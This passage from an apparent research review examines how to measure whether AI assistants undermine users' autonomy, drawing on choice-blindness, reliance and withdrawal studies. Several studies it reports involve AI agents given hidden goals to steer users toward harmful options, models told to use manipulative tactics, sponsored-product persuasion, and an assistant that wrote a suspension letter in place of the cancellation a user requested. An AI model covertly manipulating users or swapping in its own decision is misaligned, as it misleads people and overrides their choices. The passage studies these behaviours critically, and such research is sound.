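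The main criticism is that the researchers counted detections mostly from what participants volunteered. They accept that a stricter test, such as asking on every trial whether the photograph was the right one, would probably have revealed more. They also have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them, but they argue that nobody checks everyday choices in this way. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out another possible explanation, that participants were too shy to speak up.

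The choice between faces also had low stakes. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* covers choices with higher stakes. When people missed a swap, 20% of their responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% matched their original preference. So people can fail to notice that they have received the wrong option without coming to want it.

The experiments suggest that even if the nurse had read her resignation letter, she might have missed the wrong leaving date and then explained convincingly why it suited her. Her explanation would not be evidence that she had chosen that date.

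### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI writing assistant could shift people's opinions without their noticing. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early language model, and could accept it word by word. For one group, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. A control group wrote without suggestions.

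Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical model moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Only 34% of participants who already shared their model's view agreed that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, as did about 20% of those who held the opposite view.

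Jakesch and colleagues plausibly conclude that people were often unaware of the influence, but the percentages alone do not establish this. A rise from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to give a different answer, so most of those who denied any influence on their opinions could have been right. About a quarter had accepted no suggestions. Everyone's opinion may also have shifted slightly, in which case most of the denials were wrong. The survey had no reliable record of what each person thought beforehand, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

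Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised school tests moved participants' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments do not seem to explain the whole effect.

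In the second experiment, the researchers asked for participants' opinions weeks in advance. Those opinions then moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Telling people about the assistant's bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Researchers who have each person's earlier opinion can also check whether the people who moved most are the ones who report being influenced.

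For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written with an opinionated assistant, while showing them a replay of the session. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, and one denied having been influenced because they had rejected some. But participants could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then spent their next sentences arguing against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

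These writers were right that they could reject any suggestion, but they had less control over which options came up. A general question about control does not distinguish between the two. Similarly, the nurse could have refused every post the assistant suggested without ever considering any others.

### Assistants with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied advice from AI agents. They gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent and rated them again. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of goal and a set of psychological tactics to pursue it.

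| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial problems | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, financial problems | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, financial problems | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral agent.)

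Sabour and colleagues infer from the high helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but a person can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he is selling something. Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, so the last row counts only those who mentioned them unprompted, and more may have been suspicious. The agent with tactics aroused suspicion twice as often as the one without, yet people shifted about equally often with both, so suspicion does not seem to have protected them much.

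Other studies also suggest that people can notice an influence without resisting it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that always treated their behaviour as justified. A warning changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

People's reports of influence still have some value. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants with less confidence in their own expertise reported more influence from the AI, and their decisions did change more. In *First Impressions*, a study of AI summaries shown beside user reviews, people could tell to a modest degree which source had influenced them on a particular product. But they overestimated the reviews' influence in about 28% of cases and the AI summary's in only about 5%. If people generally underestimate AI's influence in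 this way, a trial that compares reported influence between an assistant and a search engine will favour the assistant.

### Unaware or unwilling?

Someone who denies being influenced may not have noticed the influence, or may have noticed it and not want to look gullible. Researchers call the wish to give a flattering answer social desirability. Privacy and tactful wording help people who are unwilling to admit influence, but they can't help people report influence they haven't noticed.

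An experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes close to separating people who do not notice an influence from people who are embarrassed to admit it. High school students gave their opinions on bussing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they discussed the subject in a group with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against their views. Many changed sides. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the answers were on file. Students who had been in favour of bussing now recalled having been against it, on average, while a control group remembered accurately. Students who were only embarrassed about changing their minds would have had little reason to give an answer that the researchers could show was false.

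A researcher could strengthen this test by paying for accuracy. Suppose that, after a month, people who used an assistant rate their wish to change careers at 5.0 out of 7 on average, and the control group rates it at 4.4. The researcher asks the assistant users what they would have answered without the assistant. No one can check a single person's reply, but because the groups were alike at the start, the average reply should be 4.4 if people know how far they have moved. She offers a random half of them a bonus for coming close to the average rating of control participants who started with similar views. The results might be as follows (the figures are invented):

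| | Average estimate of the rating without the assistant | Influence acknowledged | Influence not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The bonus would have led people to report 0.2 points of influence that they had previously been unwilling to report or had not bothered to. The remaining 0.3 points would be influence they did not know about. However, the question hints that the assistant had an effect, and people readily report effects that never occurred, as the students who read about the messy crib did. A further group with a neutral assistant should therefore answer the same paid question. If they also claim to have moved by 0.2 points, the bonus encourages guessing rather than honesty.

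A simpler method is to ask participants whether the assistant would sway other users as well as whether it swayed them. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that his participants typically found his theory plausible for others but not for themselves. A participant who gives this kind of answer about an assistant may be protecting her image, or she may sincerely believe that she is an exception. The gap between her two answers is therefore not a pure measure of unwillingness to admit influence.

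The answers are easier to interpret when people deny that anyone is influenced. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Their participants denied that the other witnesses had influenced them, however tactfully the researchers asked. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that other witnesses would not affect them or anyone else. This looks more like a mistaken theory of human behaviour than embarrassment, although people may also not like to think badly of human nature.

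Quick, repeated judgements allow a more direct check. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged over 300 trials whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. On each trial they saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. A researcher could ask each participant afterwards how often they had changed their answer and compare the estimate with the record. This would show how well people estimate their susceptibility in general, but not whether an AI influenced a single important decision, such as a career choice.

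### Is unnoticed influence a loss of autonomy?

Suppose the assistant told the nurse that years of night shifts can harm people's health. She checked the claim, thought about it and gave it some weight. By the time she resigned, she had forgotten where she first heard it, and she told the researcher that the assistant had played no part in her decision. Her report is false, but it is hard to see what autonomy she has lost. People forget where they learned most of what they know, and forgetting the source of a good argument does not make it less sound.

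The search group can also be influenced without noticing. If shoppers favour items on the right, people searching the web may well favour results at the top. Evidence that assistant users failed to notice an influence is therefore not enough to show that they are less autonomous than search engine users.

How the influence worked seems to matter more. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their capacity to reason. They had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider questions of public policy, finance or health. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and the others read cards that also favoured one side. In some of the conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative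 techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such technique when it had these instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal.

Despite this large difference, the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, and the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, the size of a shift in opinion appears to be weak evidence of whether manipulation produced it, so researchers have to examine the conversation to find out.

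Accurate facts can also mislead when the assistant chooses which ones to present. The critical points about social media may all have been true, but the writers still saw only one side. Forgetting where advice came from can also matter, because if the hospital was paying for recommendations, the nurse had to remember that the advice came from the assistant to discount it.

### Endorsement after disclosure

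One proposed test is whether a person still endorses her judgement once she knows how it arose. This fits John Christman's view that autonomous people must be able to accept the history of their motives. The nurse who forgot where she heard about night shifts would pass, since she would presumably still endorse her judgement after learning the source. The test would count against the assistant if she said, "Had I known about the fee, I would have looked elsewhere."

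*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that applied something like this test. Participants chose a book and could then keep it or exchange it for a dollar. In some conditions, a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles helped them choose. The researchers then told them the study's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. In the conditions with persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

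People tend to defend choices they have already made, so these results don't establish that nearly everyone was content with having been steered. Johansson's participants even defended choices they had not made, which means that giving reasons for a decision is weak evidence that someone would have reached it without the steering. Disclosure may also fail because people don't believe it applies to them, as happened with Aronson's participants. In the writing experiments, telling people about the bias afterwards did not reverse the assistant's effect on their opinions. They may have considered the new information and stood by their views, or dismissed it.

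The test can also overstate the effect of steering. A person who learns that a company tried to steer her may be angry enough to give up a book she would have enjoyed. Some people also change their minds whenever they get a second chance, so researchers should also offer one to people who were not steered.

An experiment could test how much endorsement proves by steering people in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant recommends charity A to a random half of participants and charity B to the rest, in a study where either choice is harmless. In the first group 65% choose charity A, compared with 35% in the second. The researcher then reveals the steering and lets everyone choose again. In each group, 3% of participants abandon the charity that the assistant recommended, so 62% of the first group and 38% of the second now choose A. Almost everyone has endorsed their original choice knowing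 about the steering, but the gap between the groups has only shrunk from 30 percentage points to 24. At least 24% of participants would therefore have ended up endorsing whichever charity the assistant recommended.

Their endorsement still has some value. Someone who thinks both charities are excellent has lost little by supporting either one. But when the alternatives lead to very different lives, as with a career or a marriage, showing that a person is willing to live with the result is much weaker than showing that their own values selected it. The researcher can make the test more demanding by presenting the arguments and options the assistant left out and making the decision easy to reverse. In the nurse's case, the researcher would have to ask before she resigns, because afterwards she has strong reasons to believe she chose well.

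### Which autonomy items survive

Questionnaire items are least likely to be valid when a correct answer requires knowledge of causes. Items about present feelings are more likely to be valid, because nothing in these experiments suggests that people are generally wrong about whether they feel pressured or willing.

| Item | What an answer can support |
|---|---|
| "The assistant influenced my decision" | Little by itself, since people both miss real influences and report imaginary ones |
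| "I would have made the same decision without the assistant" | Little about one person, but the researcher can compare a group's estimates with the control group |
| "My decision about my job reflects what I really want" | That she endorses the decision now, not where the want came from |
| "I felt free to say no" | That she felt she had a veto, not that she saw a fair range of options |
| "Nobody pushed me towards a particular option" | If she disagrees, that she noticed pressure; if she agrees, only that she noticed none |

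The experiments therefore leave felt autonomy largely valid as a measure of experience. They cast the most doubt on self-reports of authenticity, because authenticity depends on where a person's values came from. In the advice trial, the researcher should estimate how much the assistant influenced people by comparing the two groups' decisions and their initial lists of priorities, and use the questionnaire to measure how people feel about their decisions.

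## Behavioural measures of autonomy

Researchers can compare the two groups' decisions without relying on participants to know what influenced them, but they still have to interpret those decisions. Researchers developed most behavioural measures to study reliance, which means acting on an AI system's output, and they mainly wanted to know whether AI helps users reach correct answers. Anyone who uses such a measure to study autonomy must add an assumption about what an autonomous person would do.

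### Changing an answer after advice

In the standard procedure, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple scores:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's / all answers

switch rate = answers changed to match the AI's / answers that first differed from the AI's

The agreement rate is hard to interpret because it also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI. The switch rate leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases reveal nothing about reliance. But the AI may still have affected the person in those cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. For example, a woman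 already inclined to leave her job may read five fluent arguments for leaving and stop looking for reasons to stay, and the switch rate will not include this effect.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a man first rates his wish for a knee operation at 4 out of 10, the assistant recommends 8, and he changes his rating to 6, the weight of advice is 0.5 because he moved half of the way to the recommended rating.

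The switch rate and the weight of advice both require a record of what the person thought before the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes such a record, partly because it lets researchers compare people's results with the best possible combination of their own information and the AI's. But answering first, like any pretest, can change how people behave, because it makes them consider the question before they see the advice. At home, they can open the assistant without doing so.

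Suppose Ines and Paul each judge whether statements about employment law are true or false. Each first disagrees with the AI on 40 statements and switches to the AI's answer on 24 of them, so both have a switch rate of 0.60. The AI is right on 28 of the 40.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 20 of 28 (0.71) | 17 of 28 (0.61) |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 4 of 12 (0.33) | 7 of 12 (0.58) |
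| Kept a correct first answer | 8 of 12 (0.67) | 5 of 12 (0.42) |
| Correct final answers | 28 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Researchers call the proportions in the top row relative AI reliance and those in the third row relative self-reliance. Paul switched about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so he could have got about the same results by switching at random. Ines was much better at distinguishing good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to make this distinction and act on it.

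However, Ines would also have had 28 correct answers if she had switched every time without reading the statements, so her final accuracy can't show whether she judged carefully or deferred blindly. The example also has too few wrong answers to rank two people with confidence, because a difference between 4 and 7 out of 12 could easily be due to chance.

The switch rate and the measures of discrimination do not show whether users chose to defer. Paul may have learned that the AI wins 70% of such disagreements and decided to follow it unless he felt strongly. Ines may have given in whenever the AI sounded confident, and the AI may have happened to sound more confident when it was right.

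In the advice trial, the researcher can't calculate discrimination, because nobody knows whether someone should move in with a partner. She can record whether people changed their minds, but only if they had already reached a decision. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, notes that people may use AI as their main source or to explore a subject, in which case they have no initial decision to change.

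### Overriding the AI

Another approach is to count how often people reject what the AI offers:

override rate = outputs rejected / outputs offered

A high override rate does not by itself show independence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI adviser on 30.5% of trials. The advice was correct on 75% of trials, so overriding at random would have meant rejecting correct advice about 75% of the time. About two thirds of the actual overrides rejected correct advice, which means participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject.

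The experiment also compared several ways of presenting the advice. Participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice with one presentation, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI but hardly affected how well they told good advice from bad. A company could therefore raise or lower its users' override rate by redesigning the screen, without making them any better at judging advice.

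When an assistant carries out a decision, the researcher also needs to compare the result with the instruction. Yang's experiment tested six assistant responses to the same request. Participants first imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter supporting it. After the main investor pulled out, all 360 participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter, but some received a suspension letter instead.

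| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for | Finally preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing that reason | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
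| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

A researcher who recorded only whether people completed the task would have seen almost no difference between the assistant that obeyed and the one that substituted its own letter. Questionnaires would not have helped, because participants gave both assistants similarly low ratings for questioning their decision and trying to change their minds.

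When the assistant resisted openly, by contrast, every letter people sent was the one they had asked for, but many sent none, even though they only had to repeat the instruction. Some may have reconsidered and others given up, and the sending rate does not distinguish the two. The assistant's replies were also scripted and the scenario was imaginary, so people might have checked the letter more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

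### Following advice in everyday life

The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closest to measuring reliance on AI in personal decisions. About three quarters of participants said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, and giving the model information about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and 62% followed it on the problems rated most severe. They were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that at least some of them were not just doing what they had already planned.

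Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge when to rely on AI, because participants followed its advice no less often when the stakes were high. Another possible explanation is that people with serious problems have more reason to act on reasonable advice. The researchers did not assign problems or stakes at random, and automated graders rated the stakes. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought desirable. Researchers who want to measure behaviour should collect records of it, such as an appointment confirmation or the date on a resignation letter.

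Self-reports and behavioural measures can give different results for the same product. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, people whose assistant personalised its replies reported after the first conversation that they were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. On the last day, everyone did a task in which an AI suggested alternative uses for a household item. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Personalisation did not detectably change how many impossible suggestions they accepted. People whose assistant remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones.

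The two measures came from different days, so attitudes may have changed in between. The task does have an advantage over relationship advice, because the researchers could decide in advance which suggestions were bad.

### Why these measures fail in open conversation

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that measures designed for single accept-or-reject decisions do not work for conversations with a language model. A conversation has no clear point at which advice arrives, and the model can influence how a person frames the problem long before it recommends anything. The user may also accept some parts of a reply and reject others. On personal questions, there is often no standard for judging whether the user was right to rely on the model.

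In their example, a user is choosing between options A and B. The model may argue for both, or it may recommend A for reasons the user accepts, though she then chooses B. A switch rate would record no reliance in the second case, even though the model's arguments may have shaped what she looked for in an option.

As alternatives, Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking influence from turn to turn and comparing the user's drafts with the final text. One such comparison is the normalised edit distance, roughly the share of a text that someone changed. It has a weakness as a measure of autonomy, because some words matter more than others. Suppose an assistant writes a 200-word resignation letter with the wrong leaving date. A user who rewrites 60 words to sound warmer but misses the date has an edit distance of 0.30. A user who corrects only the two words of the date has a distance of 0.01,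 but she has done far more to make the letter carry out her decision. The same problem could arise with Yang's participants, since those who asked only for changes of tone got back a tidier suspension letter.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by outcomes, such as whether users achieve their goals. Reliance would be appropriate if it led to the desired result and overreliance if it did not. Researchers then don't need to know the correct answer, but whether reliance counts as appropriate depends partly on luck. This approach also takes the user's goal as given, although the assistant may have changed it.

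### The angle between a command and its result

Research on robots offers a continuous measure that needs no correct answer. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. The computer blended the person's direction with its own:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

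At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot determines the direction. The disagreement angle is the angle between what the user commanded and what the arm did:

θ = arctan2(|executed × user|, executed · user)

The multiplication signs inside the brackets stand for the cross product and dot product of the two directions. Suppose the user pushes right while the robot's own command is to move forwards at the same speed. At α = 0.5 the arm moves diagonally and the angle is 45°. At α = 0.25 the angle is about 18°. If the robot's command is also to move right, the angle is zero whatever the value of α, so the measure detects only help that conflicts with the user's command.

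Ratings of control tended to be lower when the angle was larger, and Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle could track the feeling of agency in real time, but the evidence for this is limited. They link the angle to the immediate feeling of control but tested it against questionnaire answers, which they say reflect the explicit judgement. Changing α also affected both the angle and the ratings, so the two could be correlated even if the angle adds no information beyond α. A large angle can also occur when the user steers badly and the robot takes her where she wants to go.

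A similar measure for text would need a record of what the user intended that researchers can compare with the output. A joystick supplies this continuously, because its direction and the arm's movement have the same three dimensions. A chat user who types "write my resignation letter" specifies almost nothing about the letter. If the assistant chooses a cheerful tone, it is filling a gap in her request rather than contradicting her.

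Researchers can turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculate the angle between them, but the angle would probably be close to zero for two letters that differ only in the leaving date. A more promising method is to ask users beforehand which features matter to them, such as the date, the reason and whether they would consider staying, and then count how many the output contradicts. If the nurse specified four features and the letter changed only the date, the disagreement would be one in four. Researchers would have to repeat the question during a long conversation, because people revise their intentions, and check the scores against how users react when shown the differences.

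### Paying to keep a decision

Economists can estimate how much people value control by offering them something to give it up, but a person may refuse because she expects to choose better. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates this motive from valuing control for its own sake. Participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before delegating. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it are equally attractive. Participants later put a price on the two resulting gambles with no decision attached, so a difference in price would reflect the value of control itself.

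value of deciding = price of the delegated gamble − price of the gamble from deciding oneself

Suppose a woman is indifferent between deciding and delegating, but values the gamble she gets by delegating at 110 and the one she gets by deciding at 95. She is willing to give up 15 to make the decision herself. Most participants likewise valued deciding beyond what it could earn them.

A researcher could replace the other person with an AI, but this would measure how much control people want, not how much they have. A prisoner, for example, has little control but would pay a great deal for the key to his cell. If users come to accept less money over a year for handing decisions to an assistant, they may have learned to trust it for good reasons, or they may have stopped caring about choices they once valued. The method also suits small decisions better, because offering money for control over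 a marriage or a career would offend many participants.

A simpler version lets people choose how much help they receive. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set α, starting at 0.5. In 53.6% of 192 trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, and in two thirds the participant didn't touch the dial during the trial. Perhaps most people wanted equal control, but they acknowledge that the starting position may have biased participants and that using the dial took effort. Random starting positions would help separate preference from bias, because if people tend to stay wherever they start, whether at 0.2 or 0.8, the setting is poor evidence of what they want.

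### What people do when they are free to stop

Motivation researchers use a free-choice period to measure intrinsic motivation. In the version Edward Deci introduced in 1971, students worked on puzzles, and the experimenter then left the room for several minutes. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. Deci used the time they spent on the puzzles as the measure, and students who had earlier been paid for solving them tended to spend less.

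For the advice trial, the researcher could end the formal study, pay everyone, and leave both the assistant and the search engine available for another month. She would then record which one people used, for which decisions, and how much they wrote before asking for advice. People who kept using either tool would no longer be doing so for payment.

People who continue a task during a free-choice period might still be acting under pressure from themselves. Later work by Ryan, Koestner and Deci found that people can persist because their self-esteem is at stake. Free-choice time can also underestimate autonomy, because it mainly measures interest. A man who finds comparing pension plans dull and stops as soon as he can may fully endorse the reasons for comparing them.

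### Consistency with earlier values

A researcher can also ask whether people's choices fit the priorities they stated before using the assistant. Participants give each priority a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and someone rates how well each option serves it:

fit of an option = sum of (weight × rating)

Suppose the nurse initially gives free evenings a weight of 0.6, pay 0.3 and seniority 0.1. A job in a day clinic rates 9, 5 and 3 out of 10 on these, so its fit is 7.2. A post in administration rates 5, 7 and 9, for a fit of 6.0. If she takes the administrative post, she has chosen the option that fits her stated values less well. But if she now gives evenings 0.2, pay 0.3 and seniority 0.5, the post scores 7.6 and the clinic 4.8, so the same choice is consistent with her new values.

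The calculation can't show which set of weights is more her own. People rightly change their priorities when they learn something, and a measure that penalises every change would give the highest score to someone who ignores all new information. The assistant can also distort her ratings. If it wrongly told her that administrators always finish at five, she may rate the post 10 for evenings and appear consistent. People who know the jobs should therefore supply the ratings.

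Any test of consistency needs a comparison group. In Yang's study, 70.0% of participants ended up preferring suspension after receiving the substituted letter, but so did 43.3% of those for whom the assistant wrote the cancellation without objecting. The increase was therefore about 27 percentage points.

### Taking the assistant away

Withdrawal tests measure what people can do, or are willing to attempt, once they no longer have help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments. Some participants could use GPT-5 while solving a series of problems, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and anyone could press a button to skip a problem.

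| Problems | People analysed | Solved after AI / without AI | Skipped after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The AI group solved fewer problems in every experiment, but the size of the effect in the first is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the early problems, and the AI could solve those problems for its users. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment used a pretest instead, and the effect fell from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

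Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, since guessing carried no penalty. But skipping almost certainly depends partly on ability, because a person who doesn't know how to solve a problem has more reason to skip it.

The control group had also just practised on the earlier problems, while 61% of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from AI users having practised less, rather than from any loss of skill or willingness to persist.

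Among the participants who had access to the AI, those who asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who did not use it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain these differences. The non-users did better than the control group, which solved 77%, although both groups had worked without help. The people who chose to ignore the AI therefore probably differed from the rest.

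In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints, and recorded the share of time each person worked before asking for one. People who worked longer on their own improved more, but the number of hints made no clear difference after controlling for effort. Performance with hints also overestimated how well people later did alone. The randomised comparison was less conclusive, because the group with cheap hints was slower afterwards than the group without AI but just as accurate.

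People may not notice that their success depends on the tool. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game did better with AI help but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. They still rated their success in an unassisted round higher than players who had never had help rated theirs.

Other results are more favourable to AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that participants, mainly the less educated, kept some of their gains when they no longer had the assistant, and it found no evidence of harm. But the later questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they tested what participants had learned from it more than their ability to solve a new one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that detected neither a loss of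 skill nor a lasting gain. It also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that homework marks rose and exam marks fell after students adopted AI.

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 endoscopists whose clinics introduced AI. In procedures done without AI, their detection rate for a type of bowel growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. Critics replied that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not clearly decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends introducing a tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can separate lost skill from general trends and from changes in effort or patients.

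Performing worse without a tool is not in itself a loss of autonomy. Someone who wears glasses reads badly without them but is no less autonomous. The ability to decide alone still matters, because a user who can no longer compare options for herself is less free to reject the assistant and less able to notice when it misleads her. In the advice trial, the researcher could give everyone a new dilemma without either tool and count the options and reasons they list. If the assistant group lists fewer, that is evidence of a weaker ability to decide alone, but it doesn't show whether the decisions they made with help were their own.

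### Willing delegation and stubborn refusal

The central objection to all these measures is that deferring to an AI can be an autonomous choice, and a person can also refuse its advice without acting autonomously. Suppose a man compares several assistants, decides that one understands pensions better than he does, and tells it to manage his savings within limits he has set. He accepts every recommendation, edits nothing and would pay nothing to take the decisions back. On most of these measures he looks completely dependent, even though he is carrying out a plan he made for good reasons.

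If autonomy is measured by how often users reject an assistant's suggestions, a woman who rejects all of them gets the highest possible score, even if she does so only because she can't bear to be told what to do. In that case the assistant still determines her choices, so someone who wanted her to keep her job could program it to recommend that she leave.

To classify either case, the researcher needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

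| Question | Evidence that would support calling the behaviour autonomous | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person choose this way of deciding? | She adopted it deliberately and can say when she would abandon it | Ask about her policy before the advice arrives |
| Did she know what mattered about the assistant? | She understood its record and who profits from its advice | Test her knowledge, then correct any errors and see whether she changes her policy |
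| Does she respond to reasons? | She follows well-supported advice more often than poorly supported advice | Randomly vary the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same |
| Could she stop? | She has other sources of advice and can still use them | Offer an easy way out and a period without the assistant |

Varying the reasons an assistant gives for its advice is probably the most informative test for a trial, because it doesn't depend on people's explanations of themselves. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This suggests that they were not simply obeying, although a persuasive assistant could still give them good-sounding reasons for a poor choice. The pension saver is harder to test this way because he has deliberately stopped examining individual recommendations. The researcher should instead vary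 the evidence about the assistant's overall record and see whether he withdraws his permission.

The limits of what a user delegates also matter. The nurse who sent her resignation letter unread had an override rate of zero. She may have been willing to let the assistant choose the wording, and in that respect the unread letter is no evidence against her autonomy. But she had chosen the leaving date herself and was not willing to delegate it.

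## Judging autonomy from conversation records

The log of the nurse's conversation contains both the leaving date she asked for and the letter, which gives a different date, so a reader can find the mistake even though she never noticed it. AI companies hold records like this for millions of users, who did not have to fill in a questionnaire or take part in a reliance experiment.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale analysis of conversation records that looks for signs of disempowerment. It covers about 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, the AI company where two of the four researchers work.

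### Disempowerment and disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- her value judgements are not true to her own values
- her actions are at odds with her values

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might leave his factual beliefs unchanged but press him into ranking economic needs above the nature he cares about. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates his position, which he submits because he is short of time. The nurse's letter resembles this last case.

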